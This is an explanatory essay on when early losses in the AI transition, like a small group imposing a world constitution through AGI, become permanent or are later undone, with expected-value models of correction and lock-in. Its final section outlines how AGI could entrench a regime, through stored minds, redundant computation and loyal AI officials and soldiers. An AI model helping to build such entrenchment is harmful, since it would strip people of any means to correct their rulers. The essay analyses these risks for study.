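# When early losses in the AI transition become permanent and when they are later undone

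## What it means for an early loss to last

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence comes to do most of the work, research and decision-making that people do now. One much-discussed danger is human extinction. Another is that humanity survives but ends up with less than it could have had, for example because a few people hold nearly all the power, institutions run on poor values, or resources went to the wrong owners. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how long such losses would last. Some expect them to last about as long as civilisation does. Others think later generations would correct them, or that time and competition would erase them.

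Suppose a dozen people at a single company control the first AI system that can do any job a person can do. Within a few years it gives them an economic and military lead that no government can challenge, and they use that lead to write a constitution for the world. The constitution ends hunger and leaves private life alone, but it reserves political office for the dozen and the people they name, and it gives every star system to whichever expedition gets there first. AI systems enforce both rules, even though most people would reject them on reflection, given plenty of time and good information.

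If a dozen people write a constitution that everyone else must live under, the harm depends largely on how long it lasts. If their heirs repeal it after a hundred years, it would be comparable to other bad regimes in history. But if it is still in force in a billion years, its founders will have set the terms of life for almost everyone who will ever live.

### Terms and time scales

The system in this case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The wording follows *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which first appeared in October 2022 and is now hosted by the research organisation Forethought. The paper's definition requires only roughly human-level ability, and its arguments do not depend on AI far cleverer than people.

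A partial loss is a lasting fall in the value of the future that is short of extinction or total ruin. A loss is lasting if it outlives the event that caused it, whether or not anyone later repairs it. The constitution counts as a partial loss because people under it still have decent lives. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) instead covers existential risks, meaning risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Ord, a philosopher, deliberately put aside lesser disasters such as new dark ages. The surviving but ruined societies he did include are dystopias "with little or no value", whereas the dozen founders might reduce the future's value by only a tenth.

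Self-correction occurs when a civilisation that has suffered a partial loss, or its successors, later undo that loss. The successors need not be human. Beckstead's philosophy dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), used "humanity" to cover any valuable descendants we might have. The same breadth makes sense here because AI systems may do the correcting.

The time scales make the question unusual. Humanity is about two hundred thousand years old, and Ord notes that the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more. Life that spread into space could last for trillions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use similar figures, with millions of years on Earth and plausibly trillions beyond it.

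A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether a loss lasts. Suppose civilisation lasts a billion years, every year counts equally, and the constitution reduces each year's value by a tenth while it is in force. If it falls after a century, the loss is one part in a hundred million of civilisation's potential value. If it never falls, the loss is a tenth, which is ten million times larger. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanence is therefore ten thousand times worse, in expectation, than a certain century of bad rule. A reader may reasonably distrust a calculation that gives so much weight to small chances (Beckstead spent two chapters on that worry), but it explains why the dispute is mostly about whether the loss lasts and much less about how bad the first hundred years would be. A proper measure also has to exclude whatever loss would have happened without the founders.

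### What a later repair can recover

A later government can abolish the founders' monopoly on office. Getting rid of bad laws and bad rulers stops the damage from accumulating, but it doesn't give back the years that people already spent under the constitution or revive those who died because of it.

Spent resources do not come back either. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of a race to colonise space that would "burn up our cosmic commons", an outcome he took from a model by the economist Robin Hanson. If rival expeditions use up what they reach in order to travel faster, even a wiser civilisation that arrives later will have less to work with.

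An early loss could also last because others have already settled the territory in space. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine many independent groups sending waves of colonists in different directions, after which coordination between all of them becomes permanently infeasible. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill adds that if star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to capture (defence-dominance), their first holders can keep them indefinitely. Some systems might change hands through trade or gifts, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

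So the effects of the two rules in the founders' constitution differ in how easily they can be reversed later. A parliament in the year 500 can restore elections with a vote, but it cannot call back the expeditions, and by then the star systems they reached have owners with the means to defend them. The parliament can still ask the owners to share, and they might agree. The loss of territory can therefore be reversed with the owners' consent, while nobody's consent can bring back the dead or restore burnt fuel.

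Even human extinction, the usual example of a permanent loss, might not be permanent in every respect. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation on Earth eventually. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos at around 50%. Neither outcome would bring back anyone who died, but these estimates weaken the case for treating extinction as permanent by definition and every other loss as temporary. A later generation can undo part of most losses, but the part it cannot undo usually grows with delay, so the timing of a correction matters as well as whether it happens.

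### From the singleton to path dependence

Much of the current debate goes back to a short note Bostrom wrote in 2005, based on remarks he had published in 2002. He defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or a moral code that everybody enforced on everybody else. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, and that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies allowed it to stop internal challenges.

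Bostrom also explained that a bad singleton, having no neighbours, would lack the outside pressures that can push a badly run country to improve. Such a country today falls behind its competitors, other states may invade it, its people may leave, foreign technology reaches it, and the sight of better-off neighbours encourages reformers. The founders' government in the opening case is a singleton, so any correction has to start from within. Bostrom noted that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies inside it for this reason.

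Beckstead drew attention to smaller changes. He pictured the future as a set of graphs showing things like wealth, happiness or the state of science over time. Some good deeds only move the world along these curves faster, but others change the curves themselves, and he called these trajectory changes. Preventing extinction would be an extreme example, but teaching the next generation slightly better moral values could also be one if the improvement lasted. The term is sometimes used more narrowly in later writing, and the forum post *Past and future trajectory changes* reserves it for improvements that don't work by preventing existential catastrophe.

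Beckstead linked the idea to path dependence, the social scientists' term for cases where a later outcome depends on which of several possible early events happened. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which suited early typewriters and then stayed because everyone had learned it. Beckstead was interested in effects that last far longer. He also identified the main difficulty with self-correction. We can normally assume that if we could fix a problem now, future people could fix it too, but this fails if their values have shifted so that they no longer see a problem, or if the bad arrangement has become so entrenched that changing it doesn't seem worth the effort. Both could happen in the founders' world. Children who grow up under the constitution, for example, may think it natural that office belongs to the founders' chosen heirs.

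### Three ways to define lock-in

*The Precipice* did much to popularise the word "lock-in". Ord described losing our potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote his definition, in which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". The definition in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Value lock-in* is stricter and requires that the values "can no longer be altered".

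This natural use of the word fails in an important case. Suppose that eleven of the founders die and the twelfth takes a treatment that stops ageing. The constitution lets her strike out any rule by saying so, but she avoids critics, enjoys her position, and for a million years never wants to. By Ord's wording there is no lock-in, since she could change the rules with one sentence. Yet everybody else lives exactly as they would if the rules could not be changed.

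If it is enough that change is almost impossible for the founder's subjects, the definition has to specify whose abilities count and which options they have. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object that this is often hard to do. It gets harder if AI officials designed to dislike amendments replace the founder. They would be physically able to change the rules but would never want to. Whether change is "impossible" for them has no clear answer, and doesn't seem to be what matters. MacAskill counts rulers who could alter society but won't among the central cases that the concept of lock-in should capture.

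The three authors therefore define lock-in by probability instead of ability. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if how it would turn out was notably uncertain before that time and significantly less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities still at all likely. This uncertainty is that of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and who still treats things like the weather as random. An observer who had seen a great many twelfth founders, none of whom ever amended anything, would consider the matter settled. The definition also allows a precise description of what is odd about the twelfth founder's regime, which is that it is stable against everything except one person's decisions.

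They apply the same idea to values. Global value lock-in happens when all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They are interested in lock-in that lasts at least millions of years, though not necessarily forever, and makes a real difference to how good the future is. It can also happen gradually. A ruling group could make its position a little safer each decade for centuries, and there might be no identifiable moment when that position became permanent.

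The paper acknowledges that its definition does not distinguish a rash decision to impose one person's best guess from the settled view of a society that has thought for a very long time and remains open to changing its mind, because both reduce uncertainty. Whether a lock-in is a loss is a separate question, and the paper suggests that some lock-ins, such as those of basic human rights, might be good.

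MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows of, but he still prefers to talk about "persistent path-dependence", partly because "notable" and "significantly" mark no sharp boundary, so lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path dependence. He also thinks "lock-in" suggests a state that society cannot leave, when what matters may be a moment it passed through. For example, whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the AI transition might affect the value of the far future even if the winning government later changes beyond recognition. An effect meets his own test if it could easily not have happened, should be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole span, and should predictably change how good we expect the future to be.

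The two approaches can lead to different conclusions. In an invented example, the chance that the founders' rules will govern the far future rises from 5% to 50% when they take over, and no higher because they may still resign or change their minds. Uncertainty about the rules has increased, so by the probability definition no lock-in has occurred. Yet the takeover has made a bad long-run outcome ten times as likely. MacAskill similarly says that a takeover by a global dictator who might later cede power is clearly a path-dependent event, even though the range of possible futures may stay open. His wider notion is better for judging what is at stake in an early loss. Lock-in is then the extreme case, in which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely after the event than before it.

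### Four views of what happens next

The disagreement had taken roughly its present form by the early 2020s. In his 2021 essay *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weaker parts of his case for the importance of this century. He sorted long-run futures into those that governments shape as they choose, those that competition makes predictable, and those that stay open. MacAskill gave the subject a chapter in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, and Hanson replied in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. Ord's *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory* has since put Beckstead's graphs into mathematical form, with the value of the future as the area under a curve.

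There are four positions on whether early losses last. On the first, permanence, AI gives whoever holds power the means to preserve their values or institutions for as long as civilisation lasts, and the founders' constitution may well still be in force in a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that this is feasible but do not claim that it is likely. People who expect fading think the foreseeable effects of the founders' choices would disappear over such long periods, as the effects of most past decisions seem to have done, so nobody today could say whether those choices would make the distant future better or worse. Those who trust in reflection expect the founders, their heirs or their AI advisers to eventually reason their way to better values and give up the rules themselves. On the competitive view, the constitution matters less than the founders suppose, because the groups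 that expand and fight most effectively will inherit the resources regardless of what it says.

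## How to measure a loss that may later be undone

People who hold the four positions disagree about how long the harm from the founders' constitution would last. Some also doubt that the founders would make much difference, because somebody else might have imposed similar rules. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) separates these two issues by splitting the value of an event into three factors. The note, written for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, mathematically formalizes a rule of thumb from MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*.

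### Significance, persistence and contingency

The framework deals with some feature of the world and some event that affects it. A feature can be any source of value or harm, such as a headache or the existence of human civilisation. Let V be the total value that the feature contributes if the event happens, and let T be the length of time for which the feature is present. ΔV and ΔT are the differences that the event makes to V and T, compared with what would have happened otherwise. The three factors are then:

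- significance, Sig = ΔV/ΔT, the value added or removed per unit of extra time
- persistence, Per = T, how long the feature lasts
- contingency, Con = ΔT/T, the share of that duration due to the event

When we multiply them, ΔT and T cancel and leave ΔV, the value that the event adds or removes.

MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which a feature, when present, contributes 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in periods 1 to 4. Without the event, it would be present only in periods 2 and 3, and the event adds periods 1 and 4. The feature then lasts four periods, so persistence is 4. The event accounts for half of those periods, so contingency is 1/2. The two added periods contribute 1 + 8 = 9 units, so significance, the average value per added period, is 9/2. The product is 9/2 × 4 × 1/2 = 9. As they point out, adding 1 and 8 gives the same result, so the three factors are useful mainly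 when they are easier to estimate than the total.

The definitions work best when the event makes a feature last longer without changing its value at the times when it would have been present anyway. They work badly when the event changes only how good or bad the feature is. For example, if a world government would have arrived on the same date and lasted just as long anyway, and its founders only made it crueller, then ΔT is zero, so contingency is zero and calculating significance requires dividing by zero. One solution is to choose a narrower feature, such as the government's cruelty instead of the government itself.

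MacAskill and colleagues sketch another solution, which is to change the definitions. Significance becomes V/T, the feature's average value per unit of time given the event, persistence is still T, and contingency becomes ΔV/V. In their example this gives 15/4 × 4 × 3/5, which is again 9. Significance and persistence now depend only on what happens after the event, not on what would have happened otherwise, so the crueller government is no longer a problem. But contingency is harder to estimate, because it has to cover every way the event changes the feature's value. For small changes it equals the proportional change in significance plus the proportional change in persistence, which sometimes makes it easier to estimate. They also describe a version with a fourth factor, the probability that the feature is present at all. This version suits events like a small rise in the chance that civilisation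 survives the millennium, but it adds another quantity to estimate.

If a feature contributes a fixed amount per year regardless of the event's effects, the original definitions and the three-factor alternative give the same result. The founders' constitution is close to this case, so the original definitions are good enough for it.

### "It will be undone" and "it would have happened anyway"

The unit is the value of one year without the constitution. The constitution removes a tenth of each year's value, so its significance is −0.1. If it lasts a thousand years and nobody else would have imposed anything like it, its persistence is 1,000 and its contingency is 1, so the founders have caused a loss of 100 years' worth of value.

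The claim that later generations will undo the constitution is about persistence. If they repeal it after a century, persistence falls to 100 years and the loss to 10 years' worth, while contingency stays at 1. Contingency changes if the same thing would have happened anyway. Suppose a rival company would have imposed the same rules fifty years later, and they would have ended on the same date. The rules still last a thousand years, but only fifty of those years are due to the founders, so contingency is 0.05 and the loss is 5 years' worth.

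Either objection can be right when the other is wrong. A rule that only these twelve founders would have thought of might be gone within a generation. A rule that any winner of the race would have adopted might last as long as civilisation does. The loss would then be vast, but the founders would have caused hardly any of it.

The objections also can't simply be added together, because persistence times contingency always equals ΔT, the extra time due to the event. In the case of the rival company, the founders add fifty years of bad rule whether the rules end after a century or after a billion years. So if someone already accepts that the rival would have done the same, the objection that reformers will eventually succeed adds little, unless the reformers would succeed sooner against the founders than against the rival.

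The answer also depends on which feature we measure. First-come-first-served settlement of space might have been likely under any government, but which groups end up owning which star systems could depend heavily on who won. MacAskill and colleagues note that in the simplest case, the value of the world is a sum over separate features, so one can estimate each of them and add the results. They warn that such features may often be hard to find. The monopoly on office and the ownership of star systems are probably not fully separate, since the owners will have a say in who governs.

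### Choosing a baseline

Repealing the founders' settlement rule would not take any star systems from their first owners, so the loss can continue after the rule ends. In the forum post *Visualizations of the significance*, which graphs the three factors, Jakob (2022) treats persistence as the time until the value of civilisation returns to the path it would otherwise have followed. His example is a city that can pay for either snow sculptures or stone ones, which are less pretty but last longer. Ord's measure does not require deciding when a loss is over, because it takes the whole area between the path civilisation would have followed and the path it does follow.

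Measuring the path also requires a scale. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, measures the future as a share of the best feasible one, which he defines as the outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. He supposes humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk to survival would then add 2% of the value of the best feasible future (0.2 × 0.1). Raising the quality of the future to the maximum would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much. MacAskill says these numbers are close to his own views, and if they are right, partial losses could be enormous.

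The shortfall from the best feasible future differs from the loss due to a particular event. If the world was already heading for 10% of the best feasible value, permanently losing a tenth of that 10% lowers the total by one percentage point. The other 90 points would be missing with or without the founders.

### Expected losses

Nobody knows how long the constitution will last, so the measure has to handle uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues assume that the aim is to maximise expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. One can calculate ΔV for each outcome and then take this average, but they think it will often be more convenient to use expected values within the factors. Significance is then ΔE[V]/ΔE[T], persistence is E[T] and contingency is ΔE[T]/E[T], where E denotes expected value. Their product is ΔE[V], the change in expected value.

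They warn that this is different from multiplying the expected significance, expected persistence and expected contingency, because the expectation of a product is usually not the product of the expectations. Suppose, in an invented case, that two outcomes are equally likely. In the first, the constitution lasts 100 years and nobody else would have imposed it. In the second, it lasts a million years, but a rival would have imposed the same rules a century later. Either way, the founders add 100 years of bad rule. But average persistence is about 500,000 years and average contingency is about a half, so multiplying them gives 250,000 extra years, 2,500 times the correct figure.

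This mistake is easy to make here because long duration and low contingency may well occur together. An arrangement that many different winners would have chosen is probably also hard to remove.

### A simple model of correction and lock-in

The philosophers Christian Tarsney and Eric Schwitzgebel have built fuller models of how early effects fade, but a simpler one is enough to show how the prospect of correction affects the size of a loss. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

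Suppose that a loss removes a share L of each year's value for as long as it lasts. Civilisation lasts H years, all equally valuable. The correction rate r is the chance per year that somebody undoes the loss, and it never changes. The chance that the loss is still there after t years is then e^(−rt), which shrinks by the same proportion every year. Adding this up over all H years gives the expected time under the loss, (1 − e^(−rH))/r. To turn that into a share of everything civilisation could have had, multiply by L and divide by H:

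expected share of all value lost = L(1 − e^(−rH))/(rH)

Suppose L is 0.3 and civilisation lasts a billion years. If correction takes a thousand years on average (r = 1/1,000), the expected share lost is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The table shows how this share changes with the average correction time.

| Average wait for correction | Expected share of all value lost |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.00000003 |
| 1,000 years | 0.0000003 |
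| 1 million years | 0.0003 |
| 100 million years | 0.03 |
| 1 billion years | 0.19 |
| 10 billion years | 0.29 |

Correction can be extremely slow by human standards and still remove nearly all of the loss. A correction that takes a million years, five times as long as humanity has existed, leaves a loss of only 0.03%.

Now suppose the loss can also lock in, after which nobody ever undoes it. Let λ be the chance per year that this happens while the loss is still in place. Lock-in then happens before correction with probability λ/(λ + r). If lock-in would take 9,000 years on average (λ = 1/9,000) and correction would take 1,000 (r = 1/1,000), lock-in happens first one time in ten. The expected share lost is about 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which is a hundred thousand times more than before, even though lock-in takes nine times as long as correction on average.

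A thousand-year loss takes up only a millionth of a billion-year future, so the permanent part of the expected loss outweighs the temporary part unless the chance of lock-in is below about one in a million. A longer future widens the gap. If civilisation lasts a trillion years, the temporary part shrinks to three parts in ten billion, while the permanent part stays at 0.03.

The correction rate still matters, mainly because faster correction leaves less time for lock-in. If correction took 500 years instead of 1,000, the chance of lock-in would fall from 10% to about 5%, and the expected loss would fall with it. Making lock-in twice as slow would help just as much. The chance of a permanent loss depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so it would not change if advanced AI sped up correction and lock-in by the same factor.

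No evidence supports the 9,000-year figure, and some people expect lock-in much sooner. In his Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill says he expects the variance in the value of the future (roughly, how widely possible outcomes are spread) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. A crude way to convert this into a probability is to assume a one-in-three chance that everything settles by 2100, or about one in two hundred per year. If lock-in came at that rate until 2100 and was impossible afterwards, a loss that began now would have nearly a one-in-three chance of becoming permanent, and the expected share lost would be about 0.1. MacAskill does not make this conversion, and variance also falls when good outcomes become secure. Still, the calculation shows that the expected share lost could exceed the illustrative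 0.03.

### What the model leaves out

The assumption of constant rates is probably the least realistic. MacAskill describes how a government might reach "lock-in escape velocity". Its leaders can at first be confident of staying in power for only 10 years, but they use those years to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. If they had a constant 10% chance of losing power each decade, their chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 1 in 40,000. If they instead had a 10% chance of losing power in each of these doubling stretches, their chance of lasting a billion years would be about 6%. And if the risk also halved with each new stretch, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

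The Forethought paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman adds some reasons why entrenchment might be gradual. A dominant group need not spend all the resources that stability requires at the start, or have all the technology for it, and it can put off deciding which values to preserve. The correction rate in, say, the first thirty years after a takeover may therefore be higher than later rates. It could also be lower, because the founders might be impossible to remove while they live but leave quarrelling heirs who are easy to remove.

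Uncertainty about the correction rate has a similar effect to lock-in. Suppose we assign a 90% probability to a correction rate of one in a thousand and 10% to a rate of zero. Putting the average rate, 0.0009, into the formula gives an expected loss of about three parts in ten million. But the true expected loss is 0.03, because there is a one-in-ten chance that nobody will ever undo the loss. We therefore have to calculate the loss for each possible rate and then average the losses.

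The model also gives every year equal value. If civilisation grows, as in the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, most of the value comes late, so a loss that people correct early removes an even smaller share of the total than the formula gives, and a permanent loss matters even more by comparison. If the future is short, temporary losses matter more. For a civilisation that will last only ten thousand years, an average wait of a thousand years before correction removes 3% of all value even without lock-in, the same share as the permanent loss in the billion-year case.

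Finally, the model leaves out relapse, where a corrected loss returns. If a loss returns 9,000 years after each correction on average, and each new correction takes 1,000 years, civilisation will spend a tenth of its time under the loss. With L at 0.3, that is again 0.03 of all value, though nothing has locked in. But most of this should not be attributed to the founders, because a civilisation that keeps relapsing and recovering would do so whether or not they had ever taken power, and the long-run share of time it spends under the loss does not depend on how it started. In the framework's terms, the contingency is close to zero.

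### If some stable state is bound to come

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give a general reason to expect some kind of lasting stability. If a society has a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will probably enter one given enough time. With a chance of 1 in 10,000 per year, the probability of having done so is 63% after ten thousand years and 99.995% after a hundred thousand. With a smaller yearly chance, this would take longer. They add that if stable states that now seem fairly likely ever became permanently very unlikely, that would suggest some stabilisation had already happened.

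This argument assumes that the yearly chance of entering a stable state stays fixed. If the chance instead starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves every century, the probability of ever entering such a state is only about 1.4%. The chance might fall like this if, say, each century of open politics made people more attached to it. The state must also be stable enough to last for the whole period in question. The three authors are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth and less so about billions or trillions, where they think aliens are most likely to disrupt it. In the model, a one-in-ten chance of a loss that lasts ten million years gives an expected loss of only 0.0003 of a billion-year future, a hundredth of what it would be if the loss were permanent.

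Even if the argument is right, it shows that some condition will become permanent, but not whether an early loss will. We can add relapse to the model at rate s, and have civilisation's current condition, good or bad, become permanent at rate λ. The chance of ending up permanently in the loss is then (λ + s)/(λ + r + s) for a civilisation that starts with the loss and s/(λ + r + s) for one that starts without it. With the earlier numbers (r = 1/1,000, and λ and s both 1/9,000), these are about 18% and 9%, so the founders have doubled the chance of permanent loss. If conditions become permanent much more slowly, with λ at 1/1,000,000, both chances are about 10% and differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

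In the slow case, civilisation still settles eventually and still has a one-in-ten chance of settling badly, but the founders have almost no influence on how it settles. An early loss greatly affects the outcome only if civilisation stabilises before it has had time to correct the loss and relapse many times. The speed of lock-in relative to ordinary political change therefore matters more than whether lock-in is inevitable.

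### What late correction still costs

A share of three parts in ten million can be very large in absolute terms. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. It assumes 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster (our own group of galaxy clusters), 10⁴² computing operations per second from the resources of each star, and 10¹⁷ operations per second for a human brain. The supercluster could then support about 10³⁸ simulated human lives at a time, and each century of delay loses about that many. If only biological people are counted, with ten billion around an average star, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

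A loss of 0.3 that lasts a thousand years would then mean about 3 × 10³⁸ fewer simulated lives, assuming humanity could otherwise have settled the supercluster by the time the loss began. Whether this is bad depends on one's ethics, since it mostly means that happy people never come to exist.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should come before speed. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he estimated that lowering the risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, correcting a loss a thousand years sooner is not worth an extra one-in-a-million chance of losing everything. He also considered the view that our duties are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. On that view, speed matters more, because people alive today may die before the benefits arrive. A correction in the year 1000 would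 come far too late for most of the people the constitution wronged, however small the fraction in the formula.

Later estimates of the physical loss from waiting are lower still. Because space is expanding ever faster, distant galaxies are permanently passing out of our reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that the part of the universe we can affect shrinks by about one part in five billion per year, or three galaxies out of some twenty billion. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of them, a hundred million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves what civilisation does with each galaxy by even one part in five billion. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord cautions that this is not settled science.

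Delay may also affect when civilisation ends. Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that whether faster progress is good or bad depends crucially on whether it also brings forward humanity's end. Likewise, the loss from a bad regime that holds progress back depends on whether it also delays that end. Suppose civilisation would be worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods, but the regime freezes it at 1 for one extra period. If the end date stays fixed, the values become 1, 1, 2 and 4, and the total falls from 15 to 8. If the end also comes one period later, the values become 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the total rises to 16.

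Ord counts only the galaxies that the expansion of the universe carries out of reach, and by that measure a thousand-year wait would lose just one in five million. But other people may take the rest during the wait. MacAskill thinks the sun's total output over minutes or hours would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. The founders could therefore claim nearly everything before any reformer could object.

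Even so, the founders' craft would take a long time to reach the galaxies the founders claimed. If those craft travel at 99% of the speed of light and a later government launches its own a thousand years later at 99.99%, the later craft catch up after about 100,000 light years. That is roughly the width of the Milky Way and a tiny fraction of the 16.5 billion light years we can affect in every direction. If the founders' craft already travel as fast as possible, no later craft can overtake them, but a radio message sent much later would still arrive eventually. MacAskill imagines craft that build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. Whether a repeal in the year 1000 could still recover the distant galaxies would depend on whose instructions the machines accept.

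## The case that AI could make early losses permanent

In their Forethought paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible for a state's founders to keep its officials, soldiers and spacecraft obeying its constitution in the year 1000 and every year after that, which no ruler in history has come close to doing. They argue that this would work for a wide variety of goals, good or bad. Of five claims they compare about the long-run future, they defend the one that a civilisation can make many of its features last for millions or trillions of years, but can settle into many different forms, so early events decide which one it gets. The other four are that humanity is almost certain to die out within a million years, that Darwinian pressure will turn it into whatever reproduces fastest, that moral reflection will lead it to one particular goal, and that its choices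 will stay unpredictable for ever.

To keep the constitution in force, the founders would have to record what they want, build AI systems that pursue it, stop those systems from changing, and survive disasters and enemies. Failure at any of these could eventually end the constitution, so the argument holds only if the founders can do all four.

### Why past regimes fell

Many rulers have wanted permanence. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god except Aten and put up monuments with names meaning that they would stand for ever. After he died, the old religion slowly came back, and Egyptians pulled down many of the monuments. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe four causes of such failures and claim that AI could remove each one, though they don't claim that the list is complete.

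| Cause of instability | Past example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | The "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | A world government, or something similarly extensive |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese ideology | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI officials that never die |
| Technology that favours new values | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Technological maturity, or one coalition with an overwhelming lead |
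| Revolt from within | Soldiers join a coup, or decline to stop one | Loyal AI soldiers and police, and a regime far stronger than its people |

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, possibly because most dictators lose power for other reasons before old age matters.

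Removing one cause may therefore do little to prolong a regime. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four causes has a 1% chance per year of ending a regime, so regimes last 25 years on average. Removing one cause would raise the average to about 33 years, and removing three would raise it to 100, but removing all four would leave nothing in this example to end a regime. If AI removes the causes one at a time, regimes might look almost as fragile as before until it removes the last one. This also limits what we can learn from history, since no regime has ever been free of all four.

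Technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which nobody has any major technology left to invent, would end the disruption that inventions cause. But that disruption might end well before then. A new technology can decide which values win when the competing groups are of similar strength. If one coalition already commands as many loyal AI systems as it wants, an invention is unlikely to let a powerless group overtake it. A new technology could still create a problem for a government that wants to stay in power, obey its people and leave their beliefs alone. If the technology led people to want a different government, the government would have to give up one of those three aims.

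Karnofsky gives a similar list with three additions. Governments have never been able to monitor more than a small part of what happens in their countries, and better technology would change that. It could also protect societies from natural disruptions such as a changing climate or a shortage of resources. Elected governments keep changing things to improve people's lives, but as fewer technological improvements remain, some government may decide to keep things as they are. Karnofsky thinks military competition between societies, the basis of the competitive view, is the cause of change that technology is least likely to remove.

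### Storing the constitution in a mind

Later readers decide what a written constitution means, and some of them will want to change its meaning. The people who wrote the Bible influenced the modern world far more than anyone who lived before writing, but nobody can ask them about a moral problem created by new technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing minds instead of texts. If engineers learn to copy a human brain in software (whole-brain emulation), the founders could leave copies of themselves to answer questions. If not, the founders could spend years discussing difficult cases with a newly designed AGI system and give it a huge record of their lives, from which it could predict what they would have thought.

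This could preserve both simple and complicated aims, such as democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons, or reverence for a particular religion. It wouldn't work for some aims, because they include an objection to being preserved this way.

Preserving the data is the easier part. If a computer stores a bit three times and each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage, the majority will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With eleven copies, it will be wrong less than once in a billion times. Error-correcting codes need less storage than plain copying to achieve the same reliability. If the messages are long enough and the errors are independent, these codes can make the chance of error as small as we like while multiplying the storage by only a small constant.

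Small errors could also build up in the long computation needed to run a mind. The standard solution is to split the computation into steps, run each step on several machines, and pass on the most common answer. To keep the chance of any error in a computation of w steps below δ, the chance of error in each step has to be below about δ/w. With k machines per step, that chance falls roughly as e^(−ck), where c depends on how reliable the machines are, so k has to be about (ln w + ln(1/δ))/c. The number of machines per step grows only with the logarithm of w, and the total work grows as w log w instead of w, a result that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s. Going from 10²⁰ steps to 10⁴⁰ would at most double the number of machines per step.

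These results assume that errors are independent, but a meteorite that hits a computer damages every bit at once. The founders would therefore keep copies in distant places and replace any that they lost. Suppose there are ten sites, each with an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, and the regime rebuilds every lost site by the end of the year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 10⁻²⁰, which comes to about one in a hundred billion over a billion years. The remaining dangers are worldwide catastrophes and people who set out to destroy every copy.

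### Building officials that share the goal

A perfect record of the constitution doesn't help if officials ignore it. Nobody has solved the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend for them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a system as aligned with an institution's goal if it pursues that goal at least as well as an exceptionally competent and motivated person would. Such a system can make mistakes, but it never deliberately tries to bring the institution down. Because the institution would keep many copies of everything important, accidents alone would be very unlikely to destroy it.

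Emulations of the founders could be unreliable officials. A copy of a selfish person cares about its own happiness and not that of the other copies, so the copies could end up fighting each other. Emulations would also change their minds in all the ways that people do. The paper therefore puts more weight on newly designed systems, which it also predicts will arrive earlier.

They think the founders would face an easier alignment problem than the one that worries most researchers. The founders could manage with AI of roughly human ability, so they would never have to control something much smarter than themselves. They could also ban rival systems, so their own could be slow and expensive, and they could spend years studying how each one works.

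The AI's values wouldn't have to match the founders' exactly either. If each human generation passed on 95% of the founders' values it still held, only about 8% would be left after fifty generations. An AI that started with just 80% of those values, but kept them, would hold more of them than people would after five generations. These percentages are invented, and values don't divide up so neatly, but the example shows why even an imperfect AI could appeal to someone who cares about the distant future.

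### Stopping the officials from changing

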